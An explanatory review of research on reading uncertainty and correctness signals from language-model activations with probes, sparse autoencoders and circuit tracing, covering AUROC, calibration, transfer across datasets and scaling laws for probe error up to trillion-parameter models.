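# Finding uncertainty signals inside very large language models with probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

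## Uncertainty signals, the three methods and the sizes of models studied

An uncertainty signal is anything in a language model's internal activity that tracks how unsure the model is of its answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. An uncertainty signal would help people decide whether to rely on an answer. Researchers have found candidate signals in small and mid-size models using probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. The largest models now have up to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and it is much less clear that the three methods still work at that size.

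In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. That refusal comes from later training. When the researchers removed the chat formatting and gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball".

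The output alone is a poor guide to whether the model had any information to base it on. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared how Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, processes the names of LeBron James and an invented player, Wilson Brown. The two prompts differ only in the name, so whatever makes the replies differ must appear in the numbers the model computes between the name and the reply. The researchers found a difference in these numbers at the last token of the name, in the base model, which has no chat training.

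### Four quantities that go by the name of uncertainty

Papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" for at least four quantities. One is the spread of the next-token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the usual measure of spread is the Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, apply the formula to multiple-choice questions, where the sum runs over just the four answer options. With natural logarithms:

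- probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give H ≈ 0.17;
- probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give H ≈ 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equal options.

In multiple choice questions, the spread of a model's probabilities reflects uncertainty about the answer, but in free text it also reflects choices of wording. A model split between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" has high entropy even though both answers state the same fact. Some researchers therefore measure the variation among repeated answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers to each question and computed their semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning and is zero when all ten mean the same thing.

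The chance that the answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so you can't determine it from the model's probabilities without an answer key.

The last signal is verbal confidence, which a model states in words or numbers when a user asks for it. It can depend heavily on how the user asks. Ghosh and colleagues tried three formats on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, an open family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The models had to give a number from 0 to 100 in the first format, choose one of five labels in the second, and either answer or pass in the third, under a rule that penalised errors. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the numeric format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies gave a confidence of 90 or more, but the models passed on about a quarter of those same cases in the third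 format.

These quantities are easy to confuse because they often change together, but a model can be unsure and right, or sure and wrong. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, if the 0.40 option is correct, the model answers correctly despite placing 60% of its probability on wrong options.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer without hedging when Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model declined. Their explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the mechanism that normally produces a refusal. If so, a signal of familiarity with a name can be strong even when the model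 lacks the fact it was asked for. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites experiments in which high-certainty hallucinations appeared consistently across models and tasks.

An uncertainty signal tracks how unsure the model is, and a correctness signal tracks whether its answer is right, each regardless of the other. Comparing only right answers with wrong ones doesn't show which signal a study has found, because models also tend to be unsure when they are wrong. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting answers into four groups (confident or uncertain, correct or incorrect) and changing one property while holding the other fixed.

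### AUROC and calibration

Two scores are common in this literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

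*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC and calibration error for two models on trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was better calibrated, with an error of 0.06, but worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65.

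A low calibration error is weak evidence that a model holds a useful signal, and AUROC is the better measure. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. If it had stated a confidence of 77.4% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its AUROC would have been 0.5, no better than chance. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this in their Qwen models. On the 842 questions for which they had every measure, verbal confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among samples. But agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how far a score separates questions with high accuracy from questions with low accuracy. Verbal confidence had stayed near the average, and in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset its calibrated value never rose above 0.50.

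### Where in the model a signal could sit

The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) processes information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers.

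Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes, including the residual stream at each layer and position, so a signal can be located by layer and position. Ferrando and colleagues found that the features that best separate known from unknown names are in the middle layers. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, what an early layer adds can remain readable in later layers, and the same signal may well be readable in many places.

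Where to look for an uncertainty signal depends partly on what confidence is. Kumaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the neuroscience of decisions. In a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the same signal that produced the decision, which for a language model means the token probabilities. In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer and draws on partly independent information. Only a second-order system can detect that an answer it has just given is probably wrong, because a first-order system bases both the choice and the confidence on one signal.

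Their results for Gemma 3 27B favour the second-order account. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence, and activations at the newline right after the answer explained a further 38%. This suggests that verbal confidence draws on more information than those measures capture, but does not necessarily make it more accurate. The plain average of the answer's log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than verbal confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The distinction between the two accounts still matters when deciding whether to look inside a trillion-parameter model, because if the first-order account were completely right, the output probabilities would already contain all the information available.

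### What each method takes in and gives back

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes the activations at one layer and token position and outputs a score for each question. Training one requires activations and labels, but not very many. Ghosh and colleagues used 500 questions for each model and dataset, 300 of them for training. The choice of label determines what the probe tracks. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, while Kumaran and colleagues trained one set of probes on correctness and another on verbal confidence.

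A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. Training an SAE requires activations from a lot of text but no labels. The SAEs that Patel and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B convert the 4,096 numbers at each layer into a short list of active features from a set of 32,768. Researchers use labels afterwards, to search the set for features that track uncertainty. In the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Unlike a probe, an SAE can reveal a signal that nobody thought to label.

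Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing which features influenced other features and the output. It requires the model's weights and activations, plus a second network that uses features to imitate the model's MLP layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features. People then have to label and group the features. Even with their expertise, Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

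None of these outputs proves that the model uses the signal. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and confidence at token positions where intervening changed nothing, so information can be present without affecting the output. Researchers therefore also use steering (adding a direction to the activations to see how the output changes) or patching (replacing activations in one run with those from another).

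### The models so far

Researchers have studied the internals of models that span nearly four orders of magnitude in size. At the small end, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small, individual neurons that regulate how spread out the output probabilities are. At the large end, most of the public work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for DeepSeek R1, and its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes one for Kimi K2 Thinking. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, also lists a Goodfire SAE for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

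| Model | Parameters | Method | Was uncertainty the target? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | Analysis of single neurons | Yes | *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 7 billion | Probes | Yes | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | SAE, steering | Yes | Ferrando and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 8 and 9 billion | SAE, suppression of features | Yes | Patel and colleagues |
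| Magistral Small, Gemma 3 27B | 24 and 27 billion | Probes, patching, steering | Yes | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | SAE | No, a general-purpose SAE | Neuronpedia |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | SAE | The stated aim was features for reasoning | Goodfire |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | SAE, steering | No | Goodfire |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | unpublished | Circuit tracing | Yes, among other topics | Lindsey and colleagues |

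Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest model in the rows that target uncertainty has 27 billion parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking has about 37 times as many in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to AIwire's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025), the first Kimi K2 models activate 32 billion of their trillion parameters at a time, which is close to the size of Gemma 3 27B. The total count matters for holding the model in memory, and the active count matters for computing the activations for one token.

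One way to estimate how well probes will work on larger models is to extrapolate from smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a trend in probe error across 20 base models from five families, and the fit on smaller models predicts the error of a larger one. The labels come from six safety datasets, so applying the trend to uncertainty requires assuming that it holds there too.

The models that most people use are absent from the table for a different reason. Closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the parameter counts of their flagships, and outsiders can see the text these models produce but not their activations. Kumaran and colleagues point out that most deployed systems do not expose token probabilities either. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a row only because Anthropic's own researchers traced it, and they describe its size just as "lightweight". From here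 on, "frontier-size model" means a model with several hundred billion parameters or more, or a developer's flagship of unpublished size.

A method scales only if researchers can read the signal in a very large model, identify what it represents and show that it affects the model's behaviour, all with a feasible amount of resources. Reading the signal means using it to rank questions left out of training better than chance. Identifying what it represents is difficult because, as Patel and colleagues warn, even the features they class as pure uncertainty may also encode a question's difficulty or subject. Showing that the signal affects behaviour requires an intervention. The resources include people's time for labelling as well as computing and storage.

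Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking comes closest to testing all this at a trillion parameters. Goodfire reports that it collected activations for 3 billion tokens overnight, trained an SAE on them and steered the model's written reasoning as it was being generated. Some features can therefore be read and changed in a model of that size, but Goodfire does not mention uncertainty in its account.

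## Probes that predict whether an answer is correct

A correctness probe uses a model's activations on a question to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. It needs the least compute of the three methods. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) ran models of up to 32 billion parameters and trained probes on them with two consumer graphics cards.

The idea dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true. The probability a model gives to "true" is still a standard baseline, called P(True). In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell then trained classifiers on the model's hidden activations.

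### Training a probe

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their procedure is typical, and started with about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA ask for short factual answers, BoolQ and StrategyQA ask for a yes or no, and ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple choice. Each model answered every question once, always choosing the most probable next token.

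The next step is to grade the answers. A script can check a yes or a letter against the answer key, but a correct short answer may be worded differently from the reference. Srey and colleagues graded the short answers with another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and compared its grades with a human's on 100 answers per dataset. On SciQ, Gemini's grades matched the human's 94% of the time, compared with only 55% for ROUGE-L, an older measure of word overlap. The probes with labels from the language model also had the highest AUROC. Kale grades factual answers by exact match with the accepted references, which probably marks some right answers as wrong.

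For each question, the researcher then saves one activation vector, h, and has to choose which token and which layer or layers to take it from. A common choice is the last token of the answer at the final layer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used the last answer token at the middle layer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and averaged over the layers.

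The probe itself is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a single number, and p is the predicted chance that the answer is right. If w·h + b is 0, then p is 0.5; if it is 1.39, p is about 0.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, with its 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 numbers to fit. Training chooses them to minimise the cross-entropy loss

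$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big]$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.99 for an answer that turns out wrong adds 4.6 to the sum, and a prediction of 0.5 adds only 0.69. The language model itself does not change during any of this.

A probe with thousands of weights, trained on 800 questions, can fit its training set almost perfectly and still fail on new questions. Srey and colleagues therefore kept 20% of the questions for testing, and Kale first compressed each activation vector to 128 numbers. More complicated probes don't seem to help. In Kale's comparison, logistic regression on activations from after the answer had a calibration error of 0.10 on factual questions, compared with 0.33 for a small neural network with one hidden layer.

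Testing on held-out questions from the same dataset shows whether the probe has learned anything. The harder test uses a different dataset.

### Comparison with token probabilities

Srey and colleagues' probe on the last answer token had an average AUROC of 0.82 across all their models and datasets when tested on held-out questions from the same dataset it was trained on. Token entropy averaged 0.58 and the highest token probability 0.57, both hardly better than guessing.

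This comparison overstates the advantage of activations, because both output measures reduce a reply to one number by averaging over its tokens. In four of the seven datasets, the prompt required the model to write "Answer:" before its choice, so much of the average comes from tokens that carry no information. When Srey and colleagues gave a probe the ten highest token probabilities instead of a single average, it scored 0.75, which closes about 70% of the gap between entropy and activations without using the model's internals.

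Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, set up a fairer contest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they compared a linear probe with the probability of the one token that gives the answer. On TriviaQA, they had the model write an answer and then judge it, trained a probe on the activations from that process, and compared it with semantic entropy. Their AUROC scores are:

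| Model | MMLU, answer probability | MMLU, probe | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On MMLU, the probe is a clear improvement only for Qwen3 8B. For Llama and Ministral, training on almost 100,000 labelled questions gave almost no improvement. Dakhmouche and colleagues also tried a more elaborate Bayesian version, which improved on the plain activations by 0.001 or less. The results for probes are much better on TriviaQA, where the probe also beat P(True), which scored between 0.74 and 0.83.

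A probe is most useful when the output probabilities are a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, either because the answer is free text or because the model's probabilities carry little information. When the model picks from four options and its probabilities are reasonably informative, they already contain nearly everything a linear probe can find.

### Comparison with stated confidence

In small models, probes usually predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence does. Kale compared the two on five open models, the largest being Qwen3 32B. After the model had answered, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. The probe's calibration error was also lower, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics.

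Yang and colleagues got a more mixed result with a different target. They sampled 100 answers to each question and asked how well a method predicts μ, the share that is correct. Their measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual share, so lower is better. Grading a single answer gives a noisier version of the same thing. If s is the predicted chance and C is 1 or 0 for one sampled answer, then

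$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - C)^2\big] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The last term is the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability μ, and no predictor can remove it without seeing the answer. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a perfect forecast of 0.6 still has an expected squared error of 0.24 against a single graded answer.

The probe, which reads only the question, had the lowest Brier score on all seven datasets for Olmo 3 7B and on five of seven for Qwen3 8B. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI and the largest of the three, it did not have the lowest score on any dataset. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the probe scored 0.097 for that model, compared with 0.055 for the model's stated confidence after recalibration against observed accuracy.

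A likely reason is that the model can work on the problem before stating its confidence. Yang and colleagues count the compute for a stated confidence as a full generated reply, and the compute for the probe as less than one token. The probe is still useful for how little compute it takes, but asking gpt-oss-20b for its confidence gives the most accurate estimate.

One model is not enough to establish a trend, but there are other hints that verbal confidence improves in stronger models. Kale also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose activations outsiders can't access. The confidence these models stated after answering mathematics questions had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the open models. Probes on the open models averaged 0.67. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the models differ and make different mistakes, but they suggest that the advantage probes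 have over stated confidence in small models may shrink or vanish in flagship models.

Outsiders can't currently check whether these probes work on flagship models. Shi and colleagues ran their probes on Qwen 3.5 9B, but had only outputs from the flagship models in their study. On a set of safety-related judgement tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

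### Before the answer, after it, and during reasoning

A system could use a probe that needs only the question to decide whether to search the web or call a bigger model before generating an answer. Kale measured how much accuracy this early prediction loses. The model first estimated its chance of success without solving the problem, then solved it, then estimated the chance that its answer was right. Kale trained one probe on the activations from the first estimate and another on those from the second.

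| Domain | Before answering | Before, with distillation | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The scores are AUROC, averaged over the five open models. For the middle column, Kale trained the early probe to predict the late probe's output, minimising the squared difference between the two, instead of training it on whether answers were right or wrong. At run time this probe still needs only the question, while waiting for the answer makes an estimate take more than twice as much compute. Training the early probe this way improves it in every domain, though all three versions are weak on mathematics.

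There is less evidence on how reasoning affects probes. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B to answer directly, after one sentence of explanation, or after step-by-step reasoning. On two multiple-choice datasets, probes generally did worst with the single sentence. They did better with step-by-step reasoning, but only occasionally matched or beat their performance on direct answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning made Gemma more accurate and easier to probe.

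Their explanation is that one sentence adds stock phrases with little information about correctness, while a long trace adds information, but averaging over all the tokens dilutes it. They tested the dilution claim by averaging over the answer tokens only. This helped some probes on activations but badly hurt several that use token probabilities, so dilution can't be the full explanation.

The experiments ran with the models' thinking mode switched off, so the results don't cover the very long traces that models such as DeepSeek R1 write. Kale cites *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) as evidence that a linear probe can detect correctness partway through a response. If that holds for long traces, a system could abandon a failing attempt early.

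### Transfer to another dataset

Probes lose a little accuracy when tested on a new dataset in the same format and a lot when tested on a new format. Srey and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3 8B using each dataset in turn and tested them on the others. In the table, "same format" includes training on TriviaQA and testing on SciQ, and "other format" means moving between short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice.

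| Input to the probe | Same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the prompt rather than the reply | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations, last token and final layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Token entropy | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The standard last-token probe's score drops by 0.19 when the format changes. Attention patterns are the best input within a format, but probes that use them score close to chance across formats. Probes that use token entropy score below 0.5 in both columns, so the relation learned on one dataset was often reversed on the next.

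Internal variance barely moves. It consists of just three numbers: the token entropy and two measures of how much the activations differ between layers. One of the two is the circular variance

$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar{h}_l}{\lVert \bar{h}_l \rVert} \right\rVert$$

where L is the number of layers and h̄ with index l is the activation vector at layer l, averaged over the reply. If the vectors at all layers point the same way, this is 0, and if they cancel out it is 1. A probe on three numbers has four parameters to fit, so it has little room to memorise what a particular dataset looks like. That is probably why it travels well, and also why it scores lower at home, with 0.76 against 0.82 for the last-token probe across all models.

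Internal variance is not a complete solution. For Gemma 3 12B, the broad pattern was the same, but the order of the inputs changed substantially. The two measures of variation between layers are also unstable when used alone. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders.

Some other choices also reduce the drop in performance on new datasets. Linear probes transferred better than neural networks, which seem to pick up more patterns specific to one dataset. Kale's distilled probes kept an advantage on new datasets within a domain. For Qwen3 32B with 500 training examples, the calibration error of a distilled probe rose from 0.16 on its original dataset to 0.26 on a new one, while that of a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Kale found no consistent benefit between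 domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

The most demanding transfer test uses long texts. Srey and colleagues had models write about people, artworks, cities and other subjects, split the texts into single claims, and graded each claim. For Qwen3 8B, they trained a last-token probe on 256 claims from one set of biographies. On other claims from that set, the probe's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for token entropy. On a second set of biographies, with almost the same prompt, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65. Across eight new sets, the probe averaged 0.62, while token entropy, which needs no training, averaged 0.68.

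Some of that drop may be due to grading, since the grader had reference documents only for the first set of biographies. But last-token probes trained on the seven short-answer and multiple-choice datasets did no better on long texts. They averaged 0.58 for Qwen3 8B, 0.59 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B, below token entropy for all three models. Probes on internal variance roughly matched entropy for Qwen and Llama and did slightly worse for Gemma. These probes take entropy as one of their three inputs, so they should at least match it.

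This is the most important result in the literature for anyone who wants to deploy a probe. A score of 0.82 on questions like those the probe was trained on is weak evidence of how it will do on users' questions, which don't come from a benchmark. Unless the developer has labelled examples that resemble real use, plain token entropy may be the safer choice.

### Whether the probe reads the model or the question

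The main objection to correctness probes is that they may detect how hard a question is rather than what the model knows. Models tend to fail on questions about obscure people and on long calculations. A probe could learn to recognise such questions from the activations, which represent what the question is about.

A probe can get a respectable score just by recognising a question's subject. Suppose a test has two subjects of equal size, and the model gets 90% of the questions right in one and 50% in the other. A probe that recognises only the subject has an AUROC of 0.74. Kale's probes on factual questions averaged 0.76 when applied after the answer. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a probe has plenty of opportunity to use differences in accuracy between them.

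One control is to use another model's activations. If a probe reads the model's private sense of what it knows, activations from a different model should be much less useful. Srey and colleagues ran this experiment for a practical reason: they wanted to know whether an open model could check the claims of a closed one. They gave claims written by Qwen3 8B to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. On the first set of biographies the results were:

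- 0.78 with Qwen3 8B's own activations;
- 0.75 with activations from the smaller Qwen3 4B;
- 0.75 with activations from Gemma 3 12B.

For claims written by Gemma, its own activations gave 0.74 and those of the two Qwen models gave 0.71 and 0.70. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the advantage of a model's own activations is small and uncertain. On the eight new sets, some activations from other models did slightly better than the model's own.

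This counts against the view that probes detect a model's private state, but it doesn't prove that they detect how difficult the question is. The second model is given the claim as well as the question, and it may have learned whether the claim is true, since models train on similar text and learn many of the same facts. The experiment does show that most of the signal in these probes is not specific to the model that wrote the answer.

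Comparing probes applied before and after the answer gives a second control, since the question is equally hard at both times. In Kale's results, most of the above-chance score was already present before the answer. The probe scored 0.20 above chance before the answer and 0.26 after it on factual questions, 0.13 and 0.22 on logic, and 0.13 and 0.17 on mathematics. The question's difficulty or topic could explain all of the score before the answer, but so could a signal that the model recognises the subject, like the one Ferrando and colleagues found for names. Difficulty can't explain the increase after the answer, but the answer's wording might, for example if wrong answers tend to be vaguer.

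The failures of transfer support the same conclusion. A general sense of "I know this" or of difficulty should carry over from short answers to multiple choice. The fall from 0.79 to 0.60 suggests that last-token probes rely heavily on cues about particular topics and formats, which would not carry over.

A cleaner test would use questions on which two equally capable models disagree. The question text and difficulty are then the same for both models, so a probe can tell which one is right only if the activations contain information specific to each model. Scoring probes separately within each subject would be easier, and would at least prevent a probe from scoring well just by recognizing subjects the model is good at. Patel and colleagues' four-way sorting of answers controls for neither difficulty nor subject.

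For some purposes, this objection matters little. If users' questions resemble those in the training set, a probe that recognises hard questions will still flag many wrong answers. But it will fail when the model knows an obscure fact or gets an easy question wrong, and those are the cases where access to the model's internals should have helped most.

### The largest models with correctness probes

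None of these studies trained a probe on a model with more than 100 billion parameters. The largest model they probed was Qwen3 32B, which Kale ran in a compressed 4-bit form.

| Source | Largest model with a probe | Results that extend to that size |
|---|---|---|
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | 8 billion (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral) | Comparison with answer probability, semantic entropy and P(True) |
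| Shi and colleagues | 9 billion (Qwen 3.5) | Probes for choosing between human and model answers |
| Srey and colleagues | 12 billion (Gemma 3) | Comparison of inputs, transfer to new formats and long texts, other models' activations |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 billion (gpt-oss) | Question-only probes against stated confidence |
| Kale | 32 billion (Qwen3) | Probes before and after the answer, comparison with stated confidence, transfer within and between domains |

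The most direct tests of the difficulty objection therefore stop at 12 billion parameters for borrowed activations and 32 billion for the comparison before and after the answer. A larger model knows more obscure facts, so its mistakes may depend less on how hard a question looks. If so, a probe that relies on difficulty would get worse as models grow, even if the model's own signal became clearer.

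## How probe error falls with model size and number of labels

No correctness probe results are available for models above 32 billion parameters, so the best guide to larger models is a trend fitted to smaller ones. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei fitted such a trend for a related task, telling true statements from false ones. They used 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained each probe on between 32 and 1,000,000 labels. They measured probe error as 1 minus AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

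The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer. For example, the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with a false one that names the Marine Corps. Both come from Wikidata5M, a large table of facts, so the labels can be looked up without human judgment. Wu and Wei tested the probes on kinds of fact that were absent from training. Some shortcuts remain. For statements about a person's given name, a classifier given only the words has an AUROC of 0.85.

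The study compared two probe designs. The first is the usual logistic regression on the last token at a single layer. The second, CC++, comes from Anthropic's work on blocking jailbreaks. It scores every token using all layers, smooths the scores and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5 7B, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

### The two laws

With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The seven models lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which means the error follows a power law:

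$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

N is the number of parameters in billions. For Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the error by about 14%. Every model is within 0.012 of the line.

E(N) is a floor that the probe approaches as it gets more labels. The second law describes the approach, with D as the number of labels:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

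The term 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between chance error and the floor, and the fraction is the share of that gap left to close. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. At D = B/√N, the fraction is one half. For Qwen2.5, B is 3,400, so this halfway point is about 4,800 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest.

This law is less accurate than the first. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the halfway points were 8,200 and 240 labels, and the 32-billion-parameter model needed more labels than the 14-billion-parameter one. Over all 70 measurements on Qwen2.5, the formula is typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

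The last-token probe follows the same size law, but its learning curve is gentler and takes one more constant to describe. It improves quickly at first and then slows down. On the 72-billion-parameter model, it makes half of its eventual improvement with about 15 labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it has lower error than the all-layer probe up to about 9,100 labels, and even with a million labels its error is less than 0.005 higher. The simpler last-token probe is therefore a sensible choice for uncertainty research, where training sets usually hold a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

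Those training sets are probably too small to show what the probes can do, if results from truth probes carry over. With 800 labels, a last-token truth probe on Qwen2.5 7B has covered about 78% of the distance to its error floor and is still roughly 0.08 above it. The choice of layer matters too. The best layer for the last-token probe was 64% to 80% of the way through the model in all seven Qwen2.5 models, whereas many correctness probes use the final layer.

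### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

To test whether the size law extrapolates to larger models, Wu and Wei fitted it to the smallest three or more models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. They did this for both probe designs, all six of their tasks and the three families with enough sizes. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

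Probe error doesn't differ much between neighbouring model sizes, so assuming that the next model has the same error as the last one works fairly well. This forecast is within 25% of the true error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the law.

Extrapolating to much larger models is a more informative test. The size law, fitted to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, predicted the error floors at 32 and 72 billion to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the lazy forecast. Predictions for the whole learning curve were within 0.02 only 39% of the time. The laws predict the lowest error a probe can reach much better than they predict how many labels it needs to get there.

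### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

Suppose a team wants a truth probe whose error is within 0.01 of the floor. Setting the second term of the label law to 0.01 and solving for D gives

$$D = \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\frac{0.5 - E(N)}{0.01} - 1\right)$$

At 72 billion parameters, the floor is 0.15 × 72^(−0.22), or about 0.058. B/√N is about 400 and the bracket is about 43, so the team needs about 17,000 labels. The measurements suggest this estimate is somewhat too high. The formula predicts that reaching an error of 0.10 at this size takes 3,800 labels, but the real probe needed 2,900.

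For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the same steps give an error floor of about 0.033 and a requirement of about 4,900 labels. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the probe would be more accurate and need less than a third of the labels.

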